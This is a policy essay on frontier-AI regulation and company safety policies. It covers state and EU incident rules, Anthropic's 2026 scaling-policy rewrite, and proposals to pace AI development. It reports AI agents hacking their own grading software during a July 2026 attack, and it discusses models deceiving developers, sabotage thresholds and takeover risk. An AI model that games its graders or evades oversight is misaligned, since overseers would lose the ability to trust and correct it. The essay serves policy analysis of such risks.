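California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, and all three count the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and no such harm followed, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states, although the European code would require it to report the theft within five days. This is a large gap in the state laws, because governments in a pact would want to hear of such a theft early.

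It is also debatable whether a company would have to report a case like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the states. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute whether either condition was met.

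The compute threshold leaves another gap, because the reporting duties cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the first run and later training. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less. Developers would not have to report an incident with one of those models, however capable it was, although California encourages them to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

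Governments have also largely exempted themselves. The three state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A country that wanted to promise restraint in its own use of frontier models would have almost no existing law to build on.

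### China's frameworks and its binding rules

A standards committee under China's internet regulator published the national AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework resembles a catalogue of risks and recommended responses. The second version, from September 2025, covers loss of control and openly released models more fully, and it suggests grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. Neither version has legal force, sets penalties for companies that ignore it, or identifies a capability at which a developer must stop.

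In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed body. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments but omit the most important one, to set thresholds and hold back any model that exceeds them. They are also voluntary and set no deadline for reporting incidents to the government.

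The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework came from researchers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, a developer must strengthen safeguards and control release more tightly if a model crosses a "yellow line", and must suspend development or deployment if it crosses a "red line". The risks covered include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and they overlap considerably with Karnofsky's tripwires.

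The laboratory and its collaborators then tested recent Chinese and Western models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the ones for biological and chemical risks. The exercise suggests that Chinese and Western experts could agree on similar triggers and apply them to each other's models. But developers are free to ignore the framework, and an endorsement by a state-backed laboratory does not commit the Chinese government.

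China's binding rules are older and have a different purpose. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can keep a service off the market or suspend it, which gives them more direct control over releases than any American state has. But the assessments mostly concern content, including political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules also exclude models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public, and dangerous capabilities might appear in those models first.

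Some Chinese reporting deadlines are much shorter than Western ones. General cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour, and most other operators to do so within four. These rules could cover an AI-driven cyberattack but would not cover a dangerous capability found only in a test. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no capability thresholds.

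### Process duties and their exceptions

For each set of rules, the table shows who sets the capability trigger, which safeguards the rules specify, how quickly a company must report an incident, and what penalties it could face for breaking the rules.

| Rule | Capability trigger | Named safeguards | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Company, for at least four set risks | Security measures or equivalents | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
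| California SB 53 | Company | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Company | None | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028) | Company | None | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
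| China's national framework | None | Recommendations only | None | None |
| Chinese company commitments | None | General practices | None | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Proposed by researchers | Recommendations only | None | None |

The American state laws require a company to write a framework, publish it, follow it and report what goes wrong, but they let the company choose its own capability triggers. Legislators set one trigger, the compute threshold, and crossing it leads mainly to paperwork. Illinois is an exception because its audits have someone outside the company check the company's claims, though the audits still check process.

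The European rules fit less well, because a signatory must judge its model's risks acceptable before going ahead, and the Commission can challenge that judgment and act against the model. China's binding rules are a different kind of exception. The state decides the requirements a service must meet before release, but it has not used that power to set limits on dangerous capabilities.

Lobbying explains part of this, since Route Fifty reports that California changed its bill significantly at the request of powerful AI developers. Waiting was also defensible, because legislators in 2025 did not know which tests would prove reliable, and a badly chosen threshold in a statute is hard to correct.

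These duties still have some value for an agreement between states. A government could learn from the European code's forecasts that its companies were getting close to a trigger. Incident reports could help too, if governments shared them. California may pass its reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. The state laws cannot support a promise that no American company will release a model with a particular capability, because none of them defines such a capability or prohibits the release.

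### The proposal for federal testing

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to move beyond transparency. He said the earlier laws, which Anthropic had supported, made sense because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. He thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities convinced him that frontier models posed very real risks to cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

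Amodei proposed that every model above a compute threshold undergo testing by a qualified third party, which could be a government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If they showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards for model weights and report incidents promptly.

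The proposal is structured much like the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would take the judgment about risk away from the company, which none of the American state laws does. Amodei wanted to confine the government's power to the four risks and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This is sensible, because an official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. As with the treaty, the hard part is deciding what counts as an unacceptable risk.

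The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Under that definition, the government could not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally to automate its own research, although such automation is one of the four risks. The treaty, by contrast, would pause development itself. Amodei accepted that more aggressive rules might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft. His company would be among those regulated, and the choice of threshold would affect it directly.

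### Where federal law stands

Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. In the same month as Amodei's essay, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had just released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

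By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would still have overridden state laws. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

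One of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary review has become closer to a requirement. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. The executive branch may therefore already have more influence over releases than any American statute on frontier AI provides. But a president can abandon an administrative practice much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so another government would have less reason to rely on a promise based on such a practice.

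## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the problem of acting alone

The American state laws hold a company to its own framework, so they are only as strong as what the company is willing to promise. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first of these frameworks, replaced it with a version that no longer implied it would stop work if it could not make its models safe. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in January 2025, a month after the second Carnegie paper, led the rewrite. He thought it was a mistake for a company to promise in advance to pause alone. Some of his reasons concern competitors, and an agreement between states could in principle remove them, but others concern problems with the tests that states would also face.

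### The old promise and its escape clauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, presents the policy as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy had always included an escape clause, which Anthropic had already broadened once.

Williams and Freund trace that change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US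 government to regulate. The 2024 condition is much easier to meet than the 2023 one, since any equally advanced but less careful competitor would satisfy it, and it is also looser than METR's 2023 version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists the other revisions in its changelog. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing was too immature to justify a particular number. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. This was arguably stricter, since it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed.

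In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic decided that security at this level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards. This reasoning is plausible, but the company relaxed the requirement just as it had to start meeting it. A state that wanted to relax a treaty requirement would normally need the other parties to agree.

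### What Anthropic will do whatever others do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out two lists of safeguards for each of four capability thresholds. The first list is what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

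| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve current safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
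| Helping teams with expert support to make new weapons far worse than Covid-19 | Extend current safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Models with enough access and skill to carry out high-stakes sabotage | Report on the models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
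| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, better red-teaming, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, the company's own insiders and the models' own goals |

Anthropic expected to meet the industry standard for the first and third thresholds without help. The largest gap concerns theft by states. People had generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, but version 3.0 only recommends that level of security. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It gave up promises about future safeguards, which were the promises that might have forced it to stop.

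Anthropic no longer gives a fixed list of safeguards for each future level of capability. Its recommendations instead call for a "strong argument", much like the safety cases in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge. If those third parties are national regulators, it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

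Under another provision, security need only withstand the strongest attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". An agreement between the United States and China could therefore make its own obligations easier to meet, because each country's companies would no longer have to protect their model weights from the other's intelligence services. I doubt either government would rely on this, because a party that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to steal a model first.

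Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals. Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the company's released models and some that only its staff can use, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high risk, and goes ahead partly because others would do so anyway, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

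### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix on competitors, Version 3.0 still promises to delay in some cases. Anthropic will delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it cannot yet match their safety. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but may keep working in the meantime.

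This leaves out what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The appendix does not require a delay in that case. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Because its promises to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence, it can continue when it does not know.

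Under the old escape clause, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors are careful or far behind. The two rules might lead to much the same result if companies could see what their competitors were doing. When they cannot, Anthropic would tend to keep its strong safeguards under the old rule but go ahead with weaker ones under the new rule. Governments will usually know even less about each other's AI programmes than companies know about their competitors, so an agreement that copied the appendix might never require anyone to stop.

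Karnofsky thought the opposite default would be worse, because a promise to pause unless there was proof about competitors could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody considered useful. He presented the appendix as a signal of the company's intentions and thought that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

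### Why Karnofsky gave up on the promise

Karnofsky thought the old policy had improved Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks. Because the company had publicly promised to make its models hard to jailbreak, researchers built better classifiers, and teams with other priorities helped deploy them. He doubted that this would have happened without the promise, and concluded from it that a promise works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable.

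Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would, within about two years, reach thresholds that called for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way for the company to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. The new recommendations mention only SL4, so RAND's judgement illustrates the difficulty but does not prove that the recommended standard is out of reach.

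He also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would harm the company greatly and, in his view, bring little public benefit. People were therefore under pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he said he had felt the pressure himself. A government would face the same pressure if its own finding could halt its most important AI programme while a rival's continued.

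His remaining argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", in which a developer cannot show that a model's risk is low but also cannot show convincingly that it is high. Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices build biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

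More testing had not settled the matter, according to Anthropic, because its models now passed most of the quick tests. Those tests no longer offered reassurance, but passing them did not show that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory studies are more informative, but they take so long that developers have released more powerful models by the time the results arrive. Karnofsky had hoped in 2024 that limit evaluations would replace the easy tests once those stopped being useful.

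The grey zone also undermines METR's escape clause, which relied on a company's warning to the authorities. Karnofsky now thinks this approach was too optimistic about both what the tests could show and how willing policymakers were to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. A company that paused in the grey zone would have to raise the alarm with evidence that had not convinced its own researchers. He expected the company to look deluded and its competitors to find it easier to hire staff and raise money. If the company instead invoked the escape clause and carried on, he expected nobody to react and other companies to learn that they could drop their promises without consequences.

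He did not rule out that a company should someday pause alone, but he doubted that anyone could specify the right circumstances in advance, since they would depend on the evidence and politics of the time.

### A broken promise?

Many people outside the company had taken the pause as a promise. One critic recalled Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and others said people had made career decisions on that basis. These critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause, which gave the policy its force. They argued that a company has not really committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient.

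Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he pointed out that its policy had always allowed revisions and contained an escape clause, and that this revision had taken about a year of work. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom, and that the aim had always been to shape public policy, not to pause voluntarily. In his account, companies would adopt safeguards, help people agree about the risks and give regulators something to build on.

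His earlier writing mostly supports him. The Carnegie papers included an escape clause and said regulation would be necessary in the long run. But they defined an if-then commitment as including delay where necessary, and Anthropic's policy stated its promise more firmly than its escape clause, so outsiders had good reason to rely on the promise. Critics also raised his family's financial interest in Anthropic. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, though he supported escape clauses before he worked there.

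Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that publishes a report admitting to high risk and releases the model anyway will attract much less attention than one that breaks a promise to pause. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

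They were persuaded by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely.

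Karnofsky replied similarly to the worry about other companies. He did not believe a voluntary policy would make any frontier company pause for long, so he saw little harm in companies admitting this. He thought outsiders could compare the companies' reports and press the worst to improve. On self-assessment, he said Anthropic wanted outside reviews but had little experience with them, and that a careless reviewer with access to secret information could do damage that the company would struggle to answer in public.

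Williams and Freund also argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It has since done more of this. Amodei called for mandatory federal testing in June, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in an October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

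### Whether tests lead governments to act

A more basic criticism is that nobody has shown how a capability test would make a government act. Critics said that much of the AI safety community's money and talent had gone into measuring capabilities and drafting company commitments, on the assumption that alarming results would lead to regulation. They preferred asking governments directly to limit computing power. Supporters of testing replied that it would help governments respond well once they were willing to act.

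Karnofsky agreed that political support for conditional rules had fallen well short of his hopes, but said he had seen almost none for directly slowing AI down. He noted that companies' frameworks had at least become the basis for legislation, but conceded that lawmakers had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Anthropic similarly concedes that, although it had hoped crossing a threshold would be a good moment to persuade other companies and governments to act, its own uncertainty made its case weak.

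Events later in 2026 partly support both sides. Amodei called for federal testing after Claude Mythos Preview showed its cyber abilities, and by December Congress had three serious bills before it, so capabilities can evidently change the debate. But version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks. The old policy had kept them under assessment without making them a formal category, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed even those references in February. The capability that changed Amodei's mind was therefore not on his company's list of triggers. Governments that negotiated a fixed list could make the same mistake, and would find it harder to correct.

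### The automated-research threshold

Version 3.0 also has a new threshold for automated research on AI. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so it determines when the first two promises about competitors apply. When a model crosses it, Anthropic may also have to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic dropped an earlier, lower threshold, which a model crossed if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had promised to explain, once a model reached that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

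Anthropic revised the new definition in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

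Doubling the rate is more demanding than it sounds, because progress compounds. Suppose the computing power a developer uses and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year. Its effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

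In the July revision, Anthropic answered a question that had come up inside the company. It decided that models would not cross the threshold if AI tools only made up for a decline in other sources of progress, because it wanted to identify the start of a feedback loop. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In November Anthropic had to decide whether it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. On 2 November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a document dated 9 November and published with its newest model, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements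 are compatible, but another government would struggle to tell from them whether an obligation had begun.

METR had access to much more evidence and was not certain either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

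The public cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their own work. This would be a serious problem for verification between rivals, since a country might have to reveal its methods for speeding up research to prove how fast that research was accelerating.

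Crossing the threshold called for Anthropic to carry out its own plans from version 3.0, some of which were already under way, but did not by itself oblige it to slow down. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it had tested against outside bug hunters. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) adds that Anthropic was considering another revision, to ensure that humans stayed in control of developing frontier models.

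This episode fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared a threshold crossed once doing so no longer meant an automatic pause. But it is only one case, and Anthropic may now have an incentive to declare thresholds crossed. As IT之家 notes, sceptics can point out that a prospectus is also promotional, and a company selling shares might benefit from claiming that its models will soon improve themselves.

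### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to avoid pausing alone. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only once adequate safeguards were in place. The developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement or all use the same auditor. A government could also require it by law. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law, which is one reason to involve governments.

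A shared pause would address part of Karnofsky's complaint about incentives. A company that reported a dangerous result would stop its competitors as well as itself, so it would lose less by being honest. But a company that was behind might want to report a doubtful result to slow the leader. States would be tempted to do the same, and they could not rely on the company that ran the test to settle whether the result was dangerous, because in the grey zone the company may not know.

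Anthropic's experience supports the view that strong obligations need many parties. The company that had done most to popularise if-then commitments decided that it could not keep the most demanding ones alone, although it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It is less clear whether the other parties would agree to such obligations. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all of them held back. Karnofsky doubts this, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. But a company or government that wanted a shared pause might also take advantage of a competitor that stopped alone, so doing this does not show that it would refuse a binding agreement.

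The grey zone is a problem mainly when the obligation is burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic did not know whether its models were dangerous, but it adopted the safeguards because the burden was reasonable. States might accept similar precautions on uncertain evidence, especially if their rivals had to take them too. They would probably want much better evidence before they stopped developing a model.

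## The 2026 proposals to limit the pace of AI and the US-China talks

By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Karnofsky's tripwires were based on what a model can do, while the proposals of that autumn mostly limit how fast capabilities may grow or how soon a company may use them. Some would apply before anyone had settled whether a model was dangerous. That could help in cases like Anthropic's, where the danger was unclear, provided somebody can measure how fast capabilities are growing.

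### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

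He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal would let companies continue training, but they would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

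His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as a team from METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this was possible and they could verify compliance.

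The first step improves on the companies' earlier policies on who decides, because evaluators who are at a company every day can notice what it leaves out of its reports. The trigger for slowing down, that capabilities have outrun safeguards, is much vaguer, and people within one company could easily disagree about whether it has been met.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came closer to proposing a rule. He outlined five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, general pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. Such a speed limit would make automated research the trigger. Anthropic's trouble in November with its own threshold for automated research suggests that this trigger would be hard to apply.

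Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and it then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These promises do not depend on what competitors do, but they are small enough for one company to take on alone.

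In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader, although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, also responded favourably.

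The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the president and six companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei was more favorable, saying the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Either way, the accord is a promise between American companies and their president, so it gives China nothing to rely on.

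### Four ways to set a limit

Amodei's essays left open how a government would set a speed limit for companies. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week by a group of AI forecasters, describes four options and gives tentative figures.

| Option | What a company must do | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including internal ones, for example by using all its computing power to serve customers | Whether any training is going on |
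| Compute shares | Use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How it divides its computing power |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which uses of a model count as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Keep its existential risk below a limit, such as 1 percent a month | How dangerous the company's whole operation is |

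The forecasters would start with the simple options and move towards the last one, which they consider best if a government can do it well. They would choose only one of the two middle options.

The compute shares would leave a company 5 percent of its computing power for improving its models. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, because a regulator could hardly tell safety research from capabilities research. If it used the safety share to improve its models, it would be paying for work that its competitors could use. AI Futures still assumes that some of the safety research would advance capabilities, by about as much as another 5 percent of computing power would.

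One advantage of the rule about older models is that the public would usually get to use a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would also slow progress most if AI research were accelerating quickly, so, like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, it might be acceptable to people who doubt that this will happen. Nine months is about twenty times as long as the 14 days Anthropic chose. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project later estimated that Anthropic's delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

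To apply a maximum risk limit, a government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company. They would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. In AI Futures' example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the 40 percent works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

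The arithmetic is easy to reproduce for a period of 18 months. In the example, that is how long AI at full speed takes to go from fully automating programming to surpassing top experts at nearly everything. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk per month, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover over those 54 company-months is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. But a monthly limit does not cap the total risk, which grows if the period is longer. If regulation stretched it to three years, three companies at the limit would run a combined risk of about 66 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly limit of just under 0.5 percent.

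AI Futures concedes that 1 percent is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A company at the 1 percent limit would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year, more than 5,000 times the 0.002 percent that Barten had suggested for each model. The AI Futures limit might be achievable, but it is hard to imagine a government defending it in public.

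They would also let the limit depend on China. The United States would begin with the level of risk it could achieve alone, assuming China did not regulate adequately. It could then tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones, or relax them if China accelerated. This gradual escape clause is better than one that releases a party from everything at once. But it has the same weakness as Anthropic's promises about competitors, because American assessors would have no access to Chinese companies. If each country overestimated how fast the other was moving, both could keep relaxing their limits in response to each other.

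Risk estimates are also open to abuse. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and Amodei's earlier worry about political favouritism also applies. Compute shares apply equally to every company and leave less to argue about, so they might work better between two governments that distrust each other, even though they measure risk less well.

The forecasters think the United States could begin slowing AI development without China. Slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much they rely on American work, which is disputed.

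### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only by showing that it had adequate safeguards. This is an if-then commitment with a series of triggers. Adequate safeguards are the *relaxation condition*, the requirement that must be met before a limit is loosened. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so in principle a limit might never be lifted.

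The companies would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word (strictly, each "token", which may be part of a word), assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

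perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words that came next. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a company would have to show its safeguards before going below it.

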